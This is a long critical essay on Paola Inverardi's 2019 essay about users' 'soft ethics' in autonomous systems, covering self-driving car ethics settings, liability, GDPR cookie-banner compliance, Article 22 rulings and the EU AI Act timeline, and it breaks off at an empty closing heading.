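# Paola Inverardi's 2019 essay "The European Perspective on Responsible Computing"

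## What the essay says

*The European Perspective on Responsible Computing* is a six-page essay by Paola Inverardi in the April 2019 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a worldwide society of computer scientists. Inverardi argues that software that makes decisions for people must obey the law and also respect the moral preferences of each person who uses it, and that computer scientists must design it that way.

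Inverardi is an Italian computer scientist. On her website, *Prof. Paola Inverardi*, she describes her main interests as software architecture (the high-level structure of large programs) and systems that adapt themselves as they run. She was rector of the University of L'Aquila from 2013 to 2019, so she wrote the essay while in office.

The magazine published the essay in a special section meant to draw attention to Europe, between a plan for teaching informatics in schools and an article on European supercomputers. In keeping with that aim, much of the essay surveys what European institutions had recently written and done about data and ethics. Its demands on computer scientists take up little more than the last page.

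### Which systems, and what harm

Inverardi defines an autonomous system as one that can take over from humans in supplying the information it uses to make decisions while it runs. By this definition, a heating controller is autonomous if it uses the location of residents' phones to work out when they will be home, but not if it asks them. The definition doesn't depend on whether the controller uses a neural network or ten lines of ordinary code.

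This is why she sets the term AI aside. She thinks AI techniques have made matters worse because they produce systems whose behaviour is "intrinsically opaque", but her concern is with systems making decisions, whatever technique they use. Taken literally, her definition covers a lot of ordinary software, more or less any app that now reads a sensor instead of asking the user a question. She narrows it a little by adding that the effect on anyone's moral rights depends on what the information is and how the system uses it.

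The passage on harms is thin. Inverardi writes that uncontrolled autonomous technology endangers the economy, politics and people's natural rights, and her opening paragraph mentions the unauthorised disclosure and mining of personal data. She describes no incidents, gives no figures, and mostly refers readers to other people's reports. The lack of evidence matters less because her later argument rests on dignity and, if sound, applies even to a system that has never hurt anybody.

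Inverardi then turns to what governments should do. She concedes that the debate is mostly Western and that ideas of privacy vary with a country's history and culture. But she sees a growing consensus in the West that action is needed and must eventually take the form of regulation. She considers Europe "certainly far ahead both in thinking and regulation".

### The case that Europe leads

Inverardi's main evidence on the regulatory side is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since May 2018. It binds "controllers", the organisations that determine how and why personal data are processed, and it reaches companies based outside the EU if they handle the data of people inside it. She says it aims to give individuals control over their data and international business a single set of rules. She twice ranks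 it as the most advanced such law in the world, but she supports this worldwide claim with only one comparison, to a Californian privacy law then due to take effect in January 2020, which she finds more limited in scope.

Oddly, she quotes only the law's opening article, on its general purpose. The provision closest to her subject is Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or other significant effects. *When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin et al., 2018), a white paper she cites elsewhere in the essay, discusses that article on its second page.

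Inverardi relies on Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser at the European Commission, to connect the GDPR, a data protection law, to autonomous systems. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), he called the GDPR "the first piece of legislation for AI". Nemitz argues that the law needs to protect fundamental rights and democracy where AI is concerned, just as it needed to protect personal data, and that society should accept AI only if its makers build in those principles from the start. Inverardi adopts both points. However, Nemitz worked in the Commission's justice department, and the Commission had proposed the GDPR, so his remark is not fully independent evidence that Europe leads.

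Inverardi cites three documents on the thinking side. The earliest is *Towards a new digital ethics* (2015), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Giovanni Buttarelli, who then held the post, wrote that "adherence to the law is not enough" and put human dignity at the centre of a new digital ethics. He wanted four things to work together: forward-looking regulation, accountable data controllers, privacy-conscious engineering, and individuals with real power over their data. He asked software engineers to understand and better apply "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy protection into a product from its first drafts.

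Inverardi next cites *Towards a digital ethics* (2018), the report of the EDPS Ethics Advisory Group, a panel of outside thinkers that Buttarelli had also promised. She quotes a passage on what it means to make ethical claims at all when algorithms and surveillance put pressure on the conditions of being human. The passage is typical of the report, since the group chose to work on general questions of this kind, refused to produce a checklist, and said it was not there to lay down norms. Two of the group's views are hard to reconcile with how she uses the report. The group thought that data protection regimes like the GDPR "appear inadequate to address the unprecedented challenges raised by the digital turn". Under the GDPR an organisation should collect data for a stated purpose and keep no more than it needs, whereas organisations doing big-data analysis tend to collect everything and find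 the purpose afterwards. The group also located ethics in acting for the sake of something that can "neither be calculated nor computed", which is hard to square with a proposal to represent people's ethics in software.

The third document is *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), a statement issued on 9 March that year by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that advises the President of the European Commission. The statement was to be the cornerstone of planned guidelines on AI ethics, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a news item from Delft Design for Values, the institute of the statement's rapporteur, Jeroen van den Hoven. The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it considers autonomy the capacity of persons to set rules for themselves, which makes the word "somewhat of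 a misnomer" when applied to machines, whereas Inverardi uses the word without quotation marks.

The EGE called for a worldwide process of reflection and offered nine principles, from dignity to sustainability. It also said that national initiatives within Europe were uneven and that there was a "lack of a harmonised European approach" to robots and AI. Judging by Inverardi's own sources, Europe in 2018 had a strong law on personal data and a good deal of serious writing about everything else, so "far ahead in regulation" is accurate for personal data but overstates the rest. The circle of thinkers was also small. Van den Hoven helped write both the EGE's statement and the advisory group's report, and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who also helped write that report, supplied the distinction on which the rest of Inverardi's essay depends.

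### From dignity to the user's own ethics

The EGE defined human dignity as "the recognition of the inherent human state of being worthy of respect", and wrote that autonomous technologies must not violate it. In one sentence, Inverardi infers from this that individuals must have some control over their information and over the decisions that systems make on their behalf. Her whole proposal depends on this inference.

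The EGE drew other consequences from dignity, namely that there must be limits to how algorithms classify people, especially without their knowledge, and that people must be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine. It discusses control under its next principle, autonomy, where it says that people must stay free to decide "whether, when and how to delegate" to a machine, and that users must be able to step in or switch a system off. Inverardi does not quote this paragraph, but it partly supports her claim about control. She needs a stronger right than the right to decide whether to delegate a task and to take it back. She needs people to have a right to have the machine follow their values after they delegate, and she does not argue for what this adds.

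She makes a plainer mistake when she writes that dignity "implies ownership of personal data". As European Data Protection Supervisor, Buttarelli had rejected this idea in the opinion she cites. He wrote that under EU law the analogy of ownership does not apply as such to personal information, because it is bound up with a person's individuality and nobody can waive the right to its protection. Ownership, by contrast, usually includes the right to sell. He added that control is "necessary but not sufficient". The correction doesn't undermine her argument, which requires only that people control their data.

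Human control limits a system's autonomy, because the system must respect the decisions and beliefs of the people it deals with. The more people it deals with, the less autonomy it has, since their wishes may conflict. Her example is privacy, where people differ in what they want to keep to themselves and the same person wants different things in different settings. One can imagine a camera in a shared flat where one tenant wants recordings and the other wants none.

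Inverardi turns to digital ethics to settle how wide the limits should be. Floridi defines it as the branch of ethics that studies moral problems of data, algorithms and the practices around them. Hard ethics, one of its two parts, consists of the values that legislation defines and enforces. The producer, meaning whoever builds a system and puts it into use, has to comply with them. Soft ethics, the other part, covers what people ought to do beyond what the law requires, without trying to get round the law or change it. There is always room for soft ethics because law cannot and should not cover everything. In Floridi's account, both companies and citizens practise soft ethics, but Inverardi assigns it to the user. She treats it as each individual's moral preferences and as the space where a user exercises control.

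The essay's one diagram shows autonomous systems in relation to two intersecting fields, soft ethics and hard ethics. Programmers make the system comply with hard ethics, which complies with laws. They also make it "allow representation of" soft ethics, which represents people's moral attitudes. But a system could represent a user's preferences, store them in a file, and then act against them. In the text, Inverardi asks for more than representation. She writes that during its interactions with each person the system "shall not violate her soft ethics", and that its decisions must comply with the user's moral preferences as well as with legislation. This stronger requirement is surely what she means, and it is far harder to meet than the one in the diagram.

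### The patchwork

Between its theory and its demands, the essay lists European initiatives under the heading "A patchwork of approaches". The EGE had used the word "patchwork" to complain about efforts worldwide, including the principles that AI researchers signed at Asilomar and the industry's Partnership on AI. Inverardi applies it only to Europe and uses it partly as praise, because she thinks so many scattered projects show how much European society cares about ethics.

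The list begins with the GDPR and the white paper by Larus and colleagues, which ACM's European bodies and Informatics Europe, an association of university computing departments, sponsored. The white paper's ten recommendations to policy-makers include fairness standards for automated decisions, a new European agency to oversee those decisions, and university courses in designing systems around their users' values. ACM (2018) announced a panel in Brussels on 15 March that year, where computer scientists would discuss the paper with Commission officials. The list also includes DECODE, a project of 14 organisations led by the city of Barcelona, with EU research funding. It aimed to let citizens control who sees their data, using blockchain and cryptography, and had pilots in Barcelona and Amsterdam. In Germany, an ethics commission that the transport ministry appointed in 2016 drew up 20 rules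 for automated driving. Inverardi notes that two of them concern the individual's freedom to make responsible decisions and the need to balance it against the freedom and safety of others.

Only the German rules touch on her central idea, a machine acting on its user's morals. She briefly reports that there was no consensus on whether drivers should choose their car's ethics or the state should set them. Most of the other items are about privacy or rules that would be the same for everybody.

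### What it asks of computer scientists

The phrase "responsible computing" appears once in the body of Inverardi's essay, where it introduces these demands. They are the closest thing to a definition of the phrase in the essay.

Inverardi argues that computer scientists must build hard ethics into a system by design, so that compliance with the law is part of its structure. She treats this as the better understood half of the job, though she admits that checking compliance already causes "great worries" when systems use opaque AI techniques.

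They must also leave the architecture open to each user's soft ethics. She says the system itself could allow customisation, or something could mediate between the system and the user, but she does not choose between the two. Customisation within a product depends on the producer's goodwill, while a mediator might in principle work with a product whose makers never considered users' ethics. Her acknowledgements thank EXOSOUL, her own university's project on the subject.

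Inverardi also says that users must be able to verify the systems they use, "possibly" by imposing their own ethical requirements on them. This is the least clear of her demands. To a software engineer, verifying a program means showing that it meets a specification, so presumably the user's ethics would serve as the specification. Few users could do the checking themselves, and Inverardi doesn't say who would do it or what access to the code they would have.

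Designers need a consistent way to combine a user's soft ethics with the system's hard ethics, and a way to handle several users whose preferences differ. Inverardi's framework resolves conflicts with the law, because hard ethics sets the outer bounds and soft ethics may not override it. She gives no method for resolving the case of the two tenants and their camera, only the earlier remark that a system with more people to respect gets less autonomy.

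Inverardi calls even describing one person's soft ethics "a daunting task", because everyday morality shifts between following norms, weighing consequences and judging virtues. She writes that computer scientists need to work with philosophers, sociologists and lawyers to do it. As an incentive, she cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that building ethics in may give a company a market advantage.

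In one sentence on liability, Inverardi writes that the framework should make it possible to distribute responsibility "between the system and the user(s) according to hard and soft ethics". Taken literally, this puts the fault on the system's side if the system breaks the law, and on the user if it does lawful harm because of a preference the user set. But a system has no money and cannot appear in court. Inverardi probably means the producer, who has to comply with hard ethics, though she does not say so. A year earlier, the EGE had stated that moral responsibility "in whatever sense" cannot pass to autonomous technology, and it included the obligation to pay for damage among those senses. It also asked whether humans might end up as "crumple zones", there merely to absorb liability, a concern that applies well to a user who once selected an option from a menu of moral preferences.

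That sentence does not mention individual engineers, and Inverardi does not argue elsewhere in the essay that they are personally answerable for what they build. She sets them design tasks. Sources available to her would have supported a stronger claim. The EGE called in its statement for the "social accountability of developers". Larus and colleagues wanted clear legal responsibility for automated decisions and a reconsideration of the blanket disclaimers of liability that come with nearly all software. Another article in the same special section cites the ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of July 2018, which addresses computing professionals as individuals, but the code is not among Inverardi's 23 references. She uses "responsible" to describe a way of designing systems and does not discuss who in the company should answer for a bad one.

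## The theoretical case for users' own ethics, and the objections

Set out in steps, Inverardi's central argument runs like this:

1. Human dignity requires that people have some control over the decisions systems make on their behalf.
2. The law cannot settle every moral choice, and it should not try.
3. The choices that the law leaves open belong to the user.
4. So a system must honour its user's moral preferences wherever the law leaves a choice.

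Inverardi takes her argument about the limits of law from Floridi, and few people would dispute it. Her case for control rests on the EGE's authority and one sentence of inference. She assumes without argument that the choices the law leaves open belong to the user, but other people have a stake in them too. If no law covers whether a car should give way in a car park, the choice is also open to the other driver and the company that wrote the software.

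Inverardi came closer to an argument in *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* (2022), where she wrote that a democratic society leaves people a free space for decisions that break no laws or fundamental rights, and that autonomous machines tend to occupy it. This suggests a decent defence of her assumption: if the user doesn't make these decisions, the producer will. That is convincing for choices that mainly affect the user, but much less so when they harm a stranger. She also makes the defence less clear by saying that "user" can mean an individual, a group or society as a whole. If society counts as a user, giving the choice to "the user" doesn't settle who decides.

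### What Floridi meant by soft ethics

Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, calls soft ethics "post-compliance ethics". He generally calls those who practise it "agents", which could include anybody, but the ones he names are companies, governments and other organisations, and the benefit he describes is "good corporate citizenship". In his account, people decide through ethics what kind of society they want, and so ethics shapes the law. The law then constrains businesses, which constrain what their customers can do. Individuals therefore act on their moral views about machines through public opinion and legislation, and he doesn't suggest giving them a setting on the machine.

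Floridi also attaches a condition that Inverardi leaves out, which is that soft ethics is appropriate only where regulation is already morally sound. In his view, that means the EU. He thinks relying on it would be a mistake in China, North Korea or Russia, where governments and companies disregard human rights, or in the United States, where the law itself needs changing. Inverardi was writing about Europe and may have thought the condition was met. But software is used across borders, and a system designed to put the law before its user's ethics will enforce a bad law even when it violates the user's conscience.

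Floridi uses "hard ethics" to mean the ethics that makes or shapes the law, and one of his examples is the struggle against apartheid. The 2019 essay narrows the term to values already in the law, which leaves no basis for criticising the law. Inverardi restored Floridi's wording in 2022, though she still treats hard ethics mainly as rules for the producer to follow.

The gap between a preference and an ethical judgement is bigger. Floridi is writing about what people ought to do, whereas a "moral preference" may be no more than what a user would like. A settings menu would record "I want my car to save me first", which is a preference, in the same way as "Any car ought to save its own passengers first", which is a judgement that covers other people as well as the speaker and might be wrong.

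The philosopher Jason Millar ran into this difficulty with his tunnel problem, in which a car must either kill a child or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its driver. Millar wanted buyers to choose their own "ethics package". But a reply on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out that he also thought it absurd to allow a program that swerves only to avoid males. To rule that program out, he needs a way to tell a moral conviction from a prejudice, whereas Inverardi limits users' choices only by law.

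The best reply is that respecting people doesn't depend on their being right. On Robohub, a robotics site, Millar described designers settling such questions for drivers as "paternalism by design" and compared it to paternalism in medicine. The comparison works for a patient's own treatment. But in the tunnel case the choice also affects a child, and no patient has a right to decide whether somebody else dies. So the reply supports Inverardi's claim when the chooser is the one harmed. When someone else is harmed, she still has to explain why the chooser's view should outweigh that person's.

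### The queue and the parking space

Inverardi's 2022 chapter has two small examples that test the idea better than her general statements do. In one, a system serves people strictly in order of arrival. Someone wants to give up their place to an older lady but can't, because the software has no way to do it. Inverardi adds that the system may have tied each place to a personal identifier and already sent that person's details to the service provider, but she thinks a properly designed system could handle the exchange without trouble.

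This is her strongest case. Suppose the giver is third in line and the lady eighth. If they swap, the four people between them wait as long as before, provided both errands take about the same time, and nobody has grounds to complain. But if the giver lets the lady in ahead and stays in line behind her, those four people each move back a place. A system could allow people to swap places but forbid them from letting others in ahead. Its designers would also have to decide whether people may sell their places. Offering the swap takes only a button and requires no information about anyone's moral character.

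In Inverardi's parking example, two rented self-driving cars, A and B, each carry one passenger and are heading for the same space at a mall. By default the closer car gets it. The passenger in B is in poor health and has chosen to disclose this. The passenger in A is disposed to be generous to people in poor health, so A leaves the space to B. Inverardi gives no distances and works out only this one departure from the default. The table below uses illustrative distances from the space of 20 metres for A and 35 for B.

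| Situation | Who parks |
|---|---|
| Default rule only | A, at 20 m |
| A's passenger is generous; B's is ill and discloses it | B, at 35 m |
| Both are generous; only B's passenger is ill | B, whose passenger's generosity has nothing to respond to |
| Both are generous, both are ill and both disclose it | Nobody, until some further rule breaks the tie |
| A's passenger is generous; B's falsely claims to be ill | B, at 35 m |

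The deadlock is easy to fix by having the cars go back to the default after one round of politeness, so that A parks. But then the producer's rule decides the outcome in exactly the situation where two people's ethics interact.

False claims are a harder problem. A's car receives the same message from a liar as from someone who is ill, so people can gain by lying, and generous passengers will eventually stop being generous. Inverardi compares the disclosure to signs that drivers already display, such as "baby on board", but drivers gain little by displaying those falsely. Checking the claim would mean asking for medical evidence, which is the sort of information she wants people to control. The best answer is probably a certificate from a doctor or public body, which the car could use to show that the holder qualifies for help without revealing the diagnosis. Disabled parking permits work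 roughly like this, but they depend on rules about who qualifies and penalties for misuse, so the example needs more hard ethics than she gives it.

Inverardi's label for the default, "utilitarian", is also odd, since a utilitarian would hardly ignore the illness. Suppose the next free space means an extra walk of 150 metres, and each metre causes one unit of discomfort for A's passenger and three for B's, who is ill. Sending A's passenger there causes 150 units of discomfort, and sending B's causes 450. A car that minimised discomfort would give B the space whether or not A's passenger was generous, so perhaps the example only calls for a better default. Inverardi could answer that giving way on the producer's orders isn't generosity, and that it matters for people to do these things themselves. That's fair, but a passenger who ticked "generous" months ago and is reading the news while the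 car gives way isn't doing much themselves either.

### Who should set the ethics of a car?

In a crash, people's lives can depend on the answer to the same question. Inverardi's essay cites one paper on each side of this dispute and doesn't choose between them.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed a dial that lets the passenger choose between three settings. The "altruistic" setting sacrifices the car's passengers to save other people, the "egoistic" setting does the reverse, and the "impartial" setting counts every life equally and minimises deaths. Their reasons are partly legal. A human driver who kills several pedestrians because swerving would have been fatal may escape punishment under the defence of necessity. A programmer who writes the same choice into the software is in no danger and probably can't use that defence. If the passenger makes the choice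 by setting the dial, the defence may apply again.

Because real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. Suppose a passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's life 0.4. Swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian. The car compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and takes the lower figure, so it swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, though a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve. A passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk of their own death. Contissa and colleagues question whether the defence of necessity would cover this. They leave it to regulators and courts to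 decide how much selfishness to allow, and think selfish passengers should at least pay higher insurance premiums.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argued against letting people choose their own ethics settings at all. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes their argument that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off when they all do. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the risk to one driver, Johanna.

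| Johanna's risk of death, per million journeys | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 2 | 4 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1 | 3 |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do. The same table applies to everyone else, so everyone chooses selfishly and ends up with a risk of 3, when they could all have had a risk of 2.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of student slides on Gogoll and Müller's paper, reports that in the paper's worked example, with three people in two cars, the expected number of deaths is 1 if the cars minimise harm and 1.5 if they are selfish. These figures follow if two people share one car, the third rides alone, and only one car can be saved. Harm-minimising cars always sacrifice the lone rider. Selfish cars sacrifice whoever is in the other car, which is one person half the time and two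 people the other half. Someone who doesn't yet know which seat they will occupy therefore has a one in three chance of dying if the cars minimise harm, and a one in two chance if they are selfish. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should prescribe a single setting that minimises harm for everybody affected.

The argument depends on most people choosing selfishly, and some evidence suggests they would. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most of the same people also seemed to dislike a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. If such a law put enough of them off buying self-driving cars, they would keep driving themselves, and the law could cause more deaths than it prevented.

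A middle course would suit Inverardi better than either proposal. The law could make impartiality the minimum and let passengers turn the dial only towards altruism. Nobody could then gain by being selfish, which would remove the prisoner's dilemma, and someone who believes they should die before a child does could still choose that. This also matches Floridi's description of soft ethics as what one ought to do over and above the law. But if several people were in the car, one passenger's altruism could kill the others.

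Bracanović opposes ethics settings of any kind. He objects that selfish passengers would use other people merely as a means to their own survival, and that under a mandatory setting the state would do the same to whoever was outnumbered. He compares the mandatory setting to a lottery in which doctors kill a random healthy person whenever the organs could save two or more patients. The lottery might save lives overall, but people would live in terror of it. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, and accepts that more people would die under his own proposal.

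The weak point in Bracanović's argument is that he doesn't say what a car without settings does in a dilemma. Whether it brakes in its lane or does something else, engineers who know how it will behave will know roughly who gets hit. Bracanović could reply that failing to choose among victims is different from choosing one. But Contissa and colleagues think the distinction between acting and letting things happen no longer helps once somebody has fixed the car's behaviour in advance, and that seems right.

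Inverardi cites the German rules of 2017 in support of individual freedom, but they give people less freedom than she implies. None of the 20 rules lets anyone choose the ethics a vehicle follows. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) thought it ethically questionable to force people by law to use fully automated transport, so people can still choose whether to get in. They also decide whether others may use their vehicle data, and in cars that aren't driverless, a driver may keep the power to overrule the system. Rule 4, one of the two that Inverardi mentions, balances "maximum personal freedom of choice" against the freedom and safety of others.

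On dilemmas, the commission held that nobody can program a decision between one life and another so that it is "ethically unquestionable". Its ninth rule prohibits distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though it accepts that general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable. It also prohibits people who take part in creating a risk from sacrificing people who don't, which rules out the egoistic setting. The commission also warned, in a passage Bracanović quotes, that a state prescribing the "correct" choice would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner".

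German law has since moved partly in the same direction. The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. Under a 2022 decree, a car must not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it. This wording rules out an egoistic dial setting but seems to allow an altruistic one.

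More recent work mostly uses people's views to shape a common policy. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a book that Hölzer reviewed, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that regulators should take public preferences into account. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a software component that learns crash decisions from human feedback. Consulting the public is one way of respecting people, but it differs from Inverardi's because a user in the minority still rides in a car that acts against their ethics. *The Ethical Decision Head* also describes people's preferences in these cases as "deeply inconsistent", because they favour saving the greater number in the abstract but resist it when they or their families would be harmed. This is a problem for Inverardi's approach, since designers would have to decide which of these preferences counts as the user's ethics.

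### More users, less autonomy

Inverardi remarks in the 2019 essay that more users mean less autonomy, which makes sense arithmetically. If each user's ethics independently rules out a tenth of the things a system might do, about 35% of the options remain with ten users and about 0.5% with fifty.

But a system may still make decisions when it has almost no acceptable options left. Traffic lights at a busy junction serve thousands of people who all want to go first. Since the lights have to let some people go before others, whoever programs them constantly has to overrule somebody. In cases like this, the system gains power as it gains users.

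The remark works better as advice about what designers should permit. When users disagree, the system should let them settle the question instead of choosing between them. This suits the two tenants, whose camera can stay off until they have talked. Leaving it off still favours the tenant who dislikes recording, but that is probably the right default for a camera in someone's home. The advice doesn't help when there is no time to talk or no harmless way to wait, and both are true of a car about to crash. Software that negotiates for users would be quicker, but someone would still have to write the rule for when negotiations fail.

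### Who answers for the harm

Inverardi's proposal to divide responsibility between the system and its users could let producers escape responsibility. The dial that Contissa and colleagues propose moves responsibility for basic ethical choices from manufacturers to users, and they mention as an advantage that this could make the cars easier to bring to market. The manufacturer would keep the duties that come with ordinary cars, but would otherwise be liable only if the dial allowed an illegal choice. Passengers might avoid criminal punishment through the defence of necessity but still have to pay damages.

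Users are badly placed to carry this responsibility. In the example above, a dial set to 0.6 made the car swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 0.9 and go straight when it was 0.7. The software estimates these risks, and the passenger doesn't see them. If the software estimates 0.7 when the true risk is 0.9, and the car goes straight and kills the pedestrian, the fault lies in the estimate, but the manufacturer's lawyers will want to blame the passenger's dial setting.

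Inverardi complained in 2022 that cookie notices are so complex and take so long to get through, even for experts, that people often just accept or don't accept. People would probably click through a menu of moral preferences in the same way, and under her liability proposal the click could count against them.

The tenth rule of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, by contrast, shifts accountability from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of automated systems, and to the bodies that make infrastructure, policy and legal decisions. The next rule applies ordinary product liability principles to damage that an activated system causes.

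Inverardi's best defence would be to separate blame from compensation. Someone who knowingly picks a ruthless setting has done something wrong, and it would be strange to give users moral control and then hold them responsible for nothing. But the producer could compensate the victim in every case, and recover money from the user only by proving that the user understood the setting and that the setting, rather than a faulty estimate, caused the harm. The commission already wanted records of who was in control of a car at any moment, and manufacturers could log ethical settings alongside them. If users could turn the dial only towards altruism, there would be much less to argue about, because their choices would mainly endanger people in their own cars.

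## How European law has worked in practice

Inverardi thought the GDPR was the world's most advanced attempt to give people control over their data, and that Europe was far ahead in regulation generally. She had little evidence to judge by, because the GDPR had applied for less than a year when her essay came out, but both claims can be checked against later events.

### Cookie banners

Most people encounter the GDPR through cookie banners, which request consent to tracking on websites. The GDPR requires this consent to be freely given, and regulators take that to mean that refusing must be as easy as accepting. The banners are also the closest thing so far to a large-scale trial of Inverardi's idea, because the software collects a user's preference and then has to act on it.

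In an early large audit, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) collected consent banners by five leading suppliers from the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. Only 11.8% of the 680 they analysed met three minimal conditions: no pre-ticked boxes, a refusal as easy as acceptance, and consent by an explicit act. In an experiment with 40 people, they also found that removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but an effect this large suggests that a click on "accept" is poor evidence of what somebody wants.

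Compliance has improved slowly since then. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries, at 25 points between 2018 and 2024. Their main measure of compliance was whether a banner had a "reject all" button. The rate rose from 2.94% to 30.66%, so about seven in ten still failed on this measure six years after the law took effect.

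Compliance was higher where national data protection authorities had done more, though this is only a correlation. In December 2021 the French authority penalised Google and Meta for leaving the reject option off the first screen, and Google then changed its banners across the EU. One of the study's authors works for that authority and so has some interest in finding that regulators matter, but Google's change is hard to explain except as a response to the penalty. The companies that sell ready-made banners did little to improve compliance. Cookiebot's banners had a reject button on 55.16% of pages, and those of a rival, Cookies Consent, on 13.39%.

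The true figures are probably worse. The software misses about a third of the banners that lack a reject button, and it detected only 53.2% of the banners the researchers found by hand. The sample also leaves out every site launched after 2018, because Dimova and colleagues needed archived copies from the whole period.

A better crawler would fix some of that, but no crawler can detect whether the person who pressed "accept" knew which companies would get the data or how they would use it. The chance to refuse has some value, even for somebody who dismisses a lawful banner in half a second, but I'd hesitate to call it control.

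Inverardi came to share this doubt. In her chapter for Werthner, Prem and colleagues' *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), she wrote that legislation follows problems instead of preventing them, and that it is "debatable" whether the GDPR and similar rules effectively protect users' dignity. She thought producers still held the power to preserve users' rights. This is compatible with her praise in 2019, since a law may be the most advanced in the world and still not work very well. She gave no measurements, but the banner audits support her view.

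### Fines

In its July 2024 report on the GDPR, the European Commission counted more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland's data protection authority had imposed €2.8 billion of that. Luxembourg's had imposed €746 million, nearly all of it in one fine on Amazon. These two small countries account for more than four-fifths of the total because large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

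These totals show that regulators are willing to punish the biggest companies, but not much about how much control users have. A total could rise because regulators became stricter or because companies behaved worse, and a few huge cases show little about whether an ordinary website respects a user's refusal.

### Decisions made by machines

Article 22, which Inverardi's essay does not discuss, is closer to her subject. It bans significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

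The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole. A company might avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer proposes, or by buying the computer's output from another company. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the second method in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down an applicant after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

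The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025 concerned a person who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement, but it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

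Together these judgments give people more protection than the text of Article 22 seemed to offer. But the prohibition still doesn't cover a lender whose staff really do weigh the score along with other factors. An applicant who wins gets an explanation and a review by an employee, who may reach the same decision.

### The AI Act and its postponed half

The EU's later AI Act is the best evidence for Inverardi's claim about leadership. The European Commission goes too far in calling it "the first-ever legal framework on AI" on its *AI Act* page, because China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, including a duty to let people switch off personalised recommendations. But the European law is much broader, covering systems from exam marking to the largest language models.

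Much of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, added in 2026 |
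| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Companies must now tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which the EGE asked for in 2018. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that lawmakers did not change the date this duty took effect.

Human oversight, the duty closest to Inverardi's concerns, is among the duties that were postponed. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses credit, will have to design them so that a person can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. Lawmakers moved the start of this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 but did not change what it requires.

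They did so through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", one of two sets of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and two parliamentary committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval in late June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

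The case for delay was that it would have been harsh to enforce detailed rules before anyone had written down how to meet them. Companies can show compliance by following official technical standards, but the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the change only postponed the rules and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. A job applicant could object more simply that the delay means sixteen more months without the law's protection.

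So Europe is ahead in what it has written down, and rather less so in what people can rely on today.

### The first test against the big laboratories

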